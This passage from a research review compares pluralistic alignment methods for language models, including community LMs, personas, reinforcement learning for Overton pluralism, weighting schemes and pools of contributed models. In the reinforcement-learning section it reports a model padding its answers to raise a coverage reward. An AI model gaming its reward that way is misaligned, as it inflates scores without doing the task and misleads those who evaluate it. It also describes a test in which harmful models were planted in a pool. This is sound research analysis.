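| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.1 | 42.7 | 37.9 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 34.9 |

Personas and VISPA both beat the community LMs for every model. But neither paper compares its method with the prompting baseline, which adds one sentence to the prompt. *VITAL*'s scores for this baseline are better than the personas' scores for four of the seven models. VISPA beats the baseline for all seven, but by only about two to three points for five of them.

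There are two more reasons to be cautious about the persona scores. Zhong and colleagues tell the persona model to include "2–3 core moral values" and specific rights or duties in each comment, which are the same things the test counts. They also report two scores for what appears to be the same setup with Qwen2.5 14B, 42.7 in the main results and 25.5 in a later comparison. If the lower score is right, personas do worse than the model alone.

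The number of perspectives seems to have only a modest effect on coverage. With Qwen2.5 7B as the base LLM, coverage was 38.0 percent with one persona, 43.7 percent with three and 44.3 percent with six. The choice of values also matters little. When Zheng and colleagues picked six of their 31 values at random, coverage stayed within 2.5 points of the full method for five of the six base LLMs they tested. These results suggest that a good comment on moral considerations helps a base LLM whatever the comment's exact viewpoint.

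In the tests of matching distributions, the community LMs came closer than the personas to the targets on moral scenarios for all seven models, but the personas came closer on the polls for all seven. The poll results matter more here because their targets are real opinions.

Modular Pluralism does a little better in human judgments than in the coverage scores. In the *VISPA* evaluation, two outside volunteers compared answers to 100 health situations. VISPA won 84 percent of its comparisons with the vanilla baseline, which is the base LLM alone, and 65 percent of those with Modular Pluralism. Modular Pluralism therefore did better against VISPA than the baseline did, although the study did not compare those two directly.

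### Rerunning the original test

Zhong and colleagues also ran Modular Pluralism on the original, non-medical data, using aligned Llama 2 13B. It covered 22.2 percent of the values, compared with the 29.4 percent Feng and colleagues had reported. EthosAgents, which uses personas, covered 30.0 percent, well above the rerun's score but about the same as the published one.

The other two modes also fell short of the published results. Steering accuracy was 34.5 percent in the rerun, against 52.2 percent on values and 50.8 percent on OpinionQA in the original. The distance from the target distributions was 0.56, against 0.238 on MoralChoice and 0.286 on GlobalOpinionQA. For these two modes Zhong and colleagues used only the first 1,000 cases, which may differ from the rest. For coverage they used the full set of about 3,130 situations. An average over that many should vary by only a point or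 so, so sampling and chance are both unlikely to explain the seven-point gap.

Zhong and colleagues say they used the official code and settings, but they list Mistral version 0.3, while *Modular Pluralism* mentions 0.1 and 0.2. If they attached the original training corrections to a newer model, their community LMs would differ slightly from the ones Feng and colleagues tested. Changes in the prompt or in the limit on answer length could also lower coverage. The published information does not show which of these, if any, was responsible.

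Without a vanilla score from the same rerun, we can't tell whether the whole setup gives lower scores or only Modular Pluralism does. The rerun's 22.2 percent is still above the 17.1 percent that Feng and colleagues reported for the model alone. If the same group gets lower scores for the method even on the original data, part of the method's failure on the health questions in *VITAL* may come from the setup rather than the subject.

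*VISPA* repeats the comparison and adds its own results of 30.3 percent coverage, 37.3 percent steering accuracy and a distance of 0.25. Zheng and colleagues say they reran all the baselines, but their six figures for Modular Pluralism and EthosAgents are the same as those in the earlier paper, so it is unclear whether these are new measurements.

### Training one model instead

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic do away with the extra models and train a single small one to list many perspectives by itself. They first fine-tune it on 16,000 example answers. In the next stage, the model writes a group of answers to each situation, and a program gives each answer a reward R:

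R = coverage (up to 1.5) + uniqueness (up to 0.3) + format (up to 0.2).

A sentence-similarity model measures coverage by pairing each perspective in the answer with at most one perspective on the reference list. Training then makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for its group. The uniqueness reward discourages repetition. Without it, the answers kept getting longer during training, which the researchers interpret as the model padding its answers to raise its coverage reward.

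The main test uses 2,000 situations and measures average entailment probability, which differs somewhat from value coverage. A trained Qwen model with 3 billion parameters scored 46.7. This is 19.1 percent higher than Modular Pluralism, which scored 39.2 with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 as its base LLM. GPT-5.4, a far larger OpenAI model, also scored 39.2 when prompted for several viewpoints.

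The trained model's answers averaged 327 tokens and Modular Pluralism's averaged 784, so length does not explain the trained model's lead. But its training data and the test both come from Value Kaleidoscope, so it has seen thousands of lists in the style of the answer key, and it writes in that style. Its answer about playing video games when there is no work to do includes a "right to leisure", a "right to privacy" and a "duty to self-care". The prompt for GPT-5.4 suggested historical, technical and economic viewpoints, among others, which are less likely to match a list of values, rights and duties. The lead also depends on which entailment model is used as the judge. With a different one, the 3B model and Modular Pluralism scored almost the same on situations with ten reference perspectives, at 25.8 and 26.0.

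OvertonBench is a more independent test because it starts from what real people wrote. It has 60 questions, and for each one it groups people into clusters with similar opinions. A judge model, here Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, estimates from 1 to 5 how well an answer represents each person. If r̄_k is the average rating in cluster k and there are K clusters, the score for the question is

(1/K) Σ_k 1[r̄_k ≥ 4].

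An answer with average ratings of 4.3, 4.1, 3.6 and 2.2 from four clusters would score 0.5. On this test the ranking of the two main systems reverses:

| System | Value Kaleidoscope test | OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen2.5 3B | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Trained Qwen3 8B | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism with Qwen3 14B | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| Prompted Qwen3 8B | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Prompted GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | 0.441 |

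The 3B model behind the 19.1 percent claim does worse than Modular Pluralism here. The trained 8B model does better than both, so the training carries over to new questions to some extent, but prompted GPT-5.4 scores highest. Fu and colleagues also told the judge to check whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that represents a person's view, rather than whether the whole answer does, as in the original benchmark. This suits Overton pluralism, but it makes their scores hard to compare with others on the benchmark.

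These are the most favorable outside results for Modular Pluralism, and the instruction to the base LLM may be partly responsible. Fu and colleagues added a request for diverse values and a different perspective in each sentence, which directly addresses the loss in summarizing. However, they did not test Qwen3 14B without the community LMs, so it is unclear how much of the score comes from the comments rather than from a capable model with a better prompt.

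### Newer base models

Zheng and colleagues tested two base LLMs from 2025 on the health data and got results similar to those for the older models. With the community LMs, Gemma 3 12B's coverage fell from 32.4 to 19.7 percent, while Qwen3 8B's rose slightly, from 23.0 to 25.6. Steering got worse for both. Gemma's accuracy on values dropped from 72.5 to 46.2 percent, and the rival methods also lowered it, to 51.4 with personas and at most 63.1 with VISPA. Distributions again moved closer to the polls, with the distance falling from 0.386 to 0.275 for Gemma and from 0.349 to 0.287 for Qwen.

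None of the four papers uses a 2026 frontier model as the base LLM. GPT-5.4 appears only as a competitor and a judge. The results so far give some reason to expect that a stronger model would lose accuracy if it were steered through a 7-billion-parameter model's comments. They are weaker evidence about the Overton mode, where a stronger model might also preserve more of the comments' content.

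## Whom the community models represent

### One model or many

A developer can train one model to serve people who disagree. According to *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), this approach usually assumes that a few annotators, working from one unchanging list of values, can represent everybody. The study varied who gave the feedback and how the developers processed it, and the resulting models behaved differently. A different small group of annotators would therefore probably produce a different "universal" model.

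The alternative is to build many models. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) argues for fitting models to particular communities and uses, which openly available models have made more practical. It also argues that developers should state whom they are aligning a model to, and that a lack of consensus isn't a failure they need to correct. But tailoring a model to each person is expensive, and there is little data on any one person. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* warns of echo chambers, since people who consult only a model that shares their views may never encounter the reasons for other views.

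*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) proposes aligning models to communities as a "middle ground" between one set of values for everyone and a model for each person. Modular Pluralism fits this description, though the paper doesn't call itself a middle path. It is also a compromise in its design, because the user talks to one system but a developer can add parts to it separately. The label suits the Overton mode best, because a user can see several communities' views in one answer. It fits less well in terms of control, because the base LLM still writes every answer and, in the team's own tests, used only part of what the community LMs wrote.

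### Adding communities

The main advantage of keeping the community models separate is that a developer can add a missing community without retraining the other models. The default pool has gaps because its models were trained mostly on Western text. On GlobalOpinionQA, it helped most with American answers and least with Nigerian ones.

To fill the gaps, the team used CultureBank, a collection of texts about cultural norms that draws on online communities. They divided it by continent, trained one community LM on each part, and added either the Asian or the African model to the default six. The Asian model reduced the distance from survey answers in Japan and India by 5.2 percent on average. The African model reduced it by 6.7 percent for Nigeria and Kenya. The team reports that the match for unrelated countries held steady, which is evidence that the gains didn't come only from averaging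 over one more comment, since that should have improved the match for other countries too.

The gains are small, though. With the default pool, aligned ChatGPT's distance from Nigerian answers was 0.321. A 6.7 percent reduction would bring it to about 0.30, still worse than the 0.288 it already had for the United States. With equal weights, the new model would count for only a seventh of the result. One model for all of Asia also has to represent both Japan and India, which is difficult.

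The team also tried the continental models alone and combined with the default ones. The results for aligned ChatGPT are below. Higher is better in the first two score columns, and lower is better in the last three.

| Pool | Value coverage (%) | Value steering, accuracy (%) | OpinionQA distance | MoralChoice distance | GlobalOpinionQA distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (political) | 29.0 | 73.0 | 0.346 | 0.153 | 0.316 |
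| Continental | 25.8 | 60.5 | 0.475 | 0.140 | 0.322 |
| Both | 37.8 | 78.3 | 0.470 | 0.136 | 0.300 |

The combined pool did best on every test except OpinionQA, the US survey. However, the continental models alone matched the worldwide surveys slightly less closely than the Western ones did. The combined pool's lead may therefore come as much from the number of comments as from where they come from. More comments also covered more values in the health tests, even when they all came from the same untrained Mistral model.

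The OpinionQA result shows that adding communities can worsen results for people the pool already served. In this test, the base LLM picks one comment to represent a named American group. The combined pool still contained all six political comments, but the distance was 36 percent larger than with the default pool, presumably because the base LLM often picked a continental comment instead.

The paper gives the same comparison for Llama 2 13B, but the row for the default pool repeats the 7B model's scores from another table. If the other rows are for the 13B model, the combined pool lowered that model's value coverage from 29.4 to 24.8 percent.

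### What a corpus can stand for

A community LM learns to continue the text in its corpus, so at best it reflects the people who wrote that text. A model trained on right-leaning news learns from journalists and editors, who may differ from their readers and from conservatives who read other sources. A model trained on Reddit learns from people who post, especially those who post often. Researchers, not the communities, chose and filtered these sources.

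*Modular Pluralism* reports no test of an individual community LM against members of its community. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) calls the idea that each one represents its population well "a strong and difficult-to-test assumption". Testing it shouldn't be that difficult for American political groups, though it would be harder for communities that nobody has surveyed. OpinionQA breaks its answers down by party, so the team could have asked the model trained on right-leaning news the same questions and compared its answers with those of Republicans. The team used OpinionQA only on the whole system, where steering by party improved more than steering by other attributes. This suggests that the community LMs contain some information about the parties, but not that any one of them resembles its own party's voters.

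The paper's example about putting an injured animal out of its misery shows how narrow the pool can be. Of the six comments from community models, one "completely" supports euthanasia if the animal is in pain and has no hope of recovery, and another calls it compassionate. The other four describe how vets decide, urge caution, stress kindness or weigh both sides. The only outright objection came from the base LLM. People who object may belong to religious or other communities that have no model in the pool. The American left and right might well agree about injured animals, so the lack of objections may not be a failure to represent them.

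The team acknowledges several of these problems. They note that collecting large corpora for particular communities may be hard, and that intersecting identities bring new challenges. For example, combining a model of Republicans with a model of Muslims doesn't produce a model of Muslim Republicans, whose views may differ from those of both larger groups. The team also warns that a poorly designed pool could reinforce stereotypes, and that hateful fringe communities might seek representation too. They recommend making sure that nobody has built a community LM for malicious purposes. That would exclude deliberate sabotage, but it doesn't settle whether to include a sincere community with hateful views. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* points out that pluralistic methods in general still require someone to decide which views are acceptable.

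That review also reports that many communities, particularly indigenous groups, do not want developers to collect their data and opinions to train AI. The ease of adding a community LM is a disadvantage here, since a developer can train one on a group's public text without asking its members.

*Value pluralism and AI value alignment* argues that pluralistic and collective approaches can fall short of democratic legitimacy, and that researchers should examine where the values come from and how a system measures and combines them. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, warns of "pluralistic value-washing", in which a superficial appeal to pluralism hides an approach that rests on one set of values. Modular Pluralism can at least be checked for this, because anyone can see which communities are in the pool and read their comments. But six comments that mostly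 agree could still give a false impression of breadth.

### How well models learn a community's values

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether models can tell what a community values. Both use Reddit votes as the measure.

In *CommunityBench*, a model reads a profile of a Reddit community, a post and about four comments, and predicts which comment the community preferred. The benchmark covers 6,919 communities, and GPT-4o wrote the profiles from popular posts and comments. Random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. The best of the 17 models, DeepSeek-V3, scored 40.3 percent, and GPT-4o scored 38.6 percent. Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3, a close relative of the model the community LMs start from, scored 31.4 percent. Models did worse on small communities, which a modular system would most need to add.

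GPT-4o did much better at identifying which community had produced a given pattern of votes, getting it right 84.3 percent of the time. But it kept 92 percent of that accuracy when Lin and Wei removed the votes and left only the text, so it was mostly recognizing topics and language. Community LMs could have the same problem. A model that learns to predict a community's next word will pick up its subjects and style, and may sound convincing without reflecting what its members approve of.

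*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports more favorable results for small trained models. The study used 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities to test how well models could separate comments in the top 5 percent of their community's scores from those in the bottom 70 percent. Its main measure is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen comment from the top group above one from the bottom group, so guessing gives 0.5. The best prompted model, GPT-4o, scored 0.62. Two models with 4 billion parameters each reached 0.70 and 0.71 after training with LoRA, the technique Modular Pluralism also uses. ModernBERT, which classifies text rather than writing it, reached 0.74.

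Without special prompting, the large models rejected over 80 percent of the comments that communities valued. Goyal and colleagues examined a sample of GPT-4o's errors and found that the model often marked down swearing, inside jokes and short, witty remarks.

This supports training on community data, but it doesn't show that the training in Modular Pluralism works. Goyal and colleagues trained their models on labels showing which comments a community had approved of. The community LMs learn only from the text, so popular and ignored comments count equally.

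*VASTU* also offers only weak support for having many models. ModernBERT scored 0.74 on average with a separate version for each community and 0.73 with one version trained on all 15. The separate versions matched the shared one with far less data each, which is an achievement. But most of the benefit came from learning from community votes, which a single model can also do.

Neither benchmark measures a community's values directly. Votes also depend on when a comment appeared, how many people saw it and how others had already voted. The comments in *VASTU* date from 2016 and 2017, and neither study tests a 2026 frontier model.

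### Who sets the weights

In the distributional mode, someone also has to decide how much weight each community gets. In the earlier example, comments from three communities led to "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and equal weights, the default, gave 0.53. If the communities make up 20, 30 and 50 percent of the population, weighting by those shares gives 0.18 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.43, which changes the majority answer from "yes" to "no".

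Now suppose the developer keeps equal weights but trains two models for the first community, one on its news and one on its forum posts, and both lead to 0.9. The average rises to (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2)/4, or about 0.63. The default pool also depends on how many models each group gets. Left, center and right have two each, so each has a third of the weight. Adding one more right-leaning model would raise the right's share from 33 to 43 percent.

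According to Wu and Bodhwani, weights based on population shares give a valid estimate of opinion only if the components divide the population into justified groups and each weight matches the size of its group. The default pool doesn't meet this condition, because the same person may read right-leaning news and post on a non-political forum. Other aims, such as protecting minorities or helping the group that the system serves worst, would justify different weights. To explain what the combined number means, a developer needs to say which aim the weights serve.

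Wu and Bodhwani also point out that no weighting can make up for a group that is missing from the pool. Suppose a fourth community makes up 40 percent of the population, only 5 percent of its members would say yes, and the other three together average 0.53. The true figure for the whole population is then about 0.34. A developer could reach 0.34 without the fourth community by giving more weight to the third, which has the lowest probability, but the same weights would fail on a question where the third and fourth communities disagree strongly.

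A model can match a population's overall answers while misrepresenting the groups within it. In Wu and Bodhwani's hypothetical example, 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another, equally large group choose an option. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still gets the correct total of 50 percent. A test like GlobalOpinionQA, which compares the combined answer with a country's total, can't detect this error.

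### Models from contributors

The lead author's later work suggests that people should contribute models themselves instead of having researchers build models of them. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules*, argue that any single LLM underrepresents the world's data, skills and people. Their evidence on data and skills concerns models from 2024 and earlier, and newer models have probably weakened it. Their argument about people depends less on how capable models are. A small, fairly homogeneous group of developers makes the decisions, and companies have little incentive to serve communities that bring no obvious profit. More people would have a say if anyone could contribute a model.

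Feng and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that developers could keep improving a single model. They reply that further training can damage existing skills and still leaves most users without a say. The second is that people could collaborate on a single model by contributing data or ratings. Feng and colleagues accept that this is possible but think sharing whole models is more natural, since people already do it. The researchers counted over 1.2 million openly available models in January 2025. They also admit that not everyone can train a model, and that this is especially true of people who are already underrepresented. To address this, they suggest software that would turn a few sentences of feedback into a new model.

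Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the idea into practice in *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*. They approached 236 researchers, obtained 61 models and kept the 32 that scored best on their tests. They then used 14 methods to combine up to 32 models at a time. Some methods choose one model for each question, others have the models revise their answers using each other's, and others merge the models' parameters.

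Three of the tests concern human diversity. The best combined systems beat the stronger of two large models by an average of 21.58 percent, which matches the average relative gain on the first two tests. The score rose from 64.8 to 68.6 percent on CulturalBench, which tests knowledge of cultures, and from 56.3 to 77.3 percent on judging values in situations from Value Kaleidoscope. On the third test, InfinityChat, which uses open-ended questions, the combined systems' answers were more varied and better according to an automatic judge.

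Most of the average gain comes from Value Kaleidoscope, where the result should be read with some caution. The winning method, Model Swarms, searches for parameters that do well on a development set, so it may have learned the format of the task. A method in which the models only read and revise each other's answers, without any training, scored 58.7 percent, within the margin of error of the large model's 56.3. The answer key also still comes from GPT-4.

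The researchers ran a control that the *Modular Pluralism* experiments lacked. They kept the number of models at eight and varied how different the models were. Average performance on general tasks was 14.5 percent higher with eight distinct models than with eight copies of one model, and 18.8 percent higher with an international pool than with an all-American one. Variety therefore helps even without adding models. But these models differed mainly in their research aims and training methods. The contributors were academics, and their models were not meant to represent communities' values.

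Choosing one model per question worked worse as the pool grew, because each added candidate makes it harder to find the right one. One such method, which tries models in order until one is confident enough, fell from 53.7 percent accuracy on mathematics problems with two models to 38.2 percent with 32. This is a concern for steerable pluralism, where the base LLM must choose one comment. With more communities, a suitable comment is more likely to exist but harder to find, which might explain why the larger pool did worse on the US survey.

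Relying on one chosen model is also risky when a contributor is malicious. When Feng and colleagues replaced two of eight models with deliberately harmful ones, a system that chose from the models' descriptions picked a harmful model for 82 to 93 percent of questions. It scored 19 percent on a test of truthfulness, compared with 65 percent for the six good models alone. Two methods that combined several models' answers still performed well. This result favors the Overton mode over the steerable one for hateful or manipulative communities, although the harmful models in this test were built to cause damage rather than to express a community's views.

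"Participation" in this study means only that researchers agreed to the use of models they had already released. According to the paper, the systems were "assembled and operated centrally, by us", and the work does not put collective governance into practice. Contributors can withdraw their models, which gives them more control than the people whose news articles and Reddit posts were used to train the original community LMs. But the research team decided which 32 models to keep and how to combine them.
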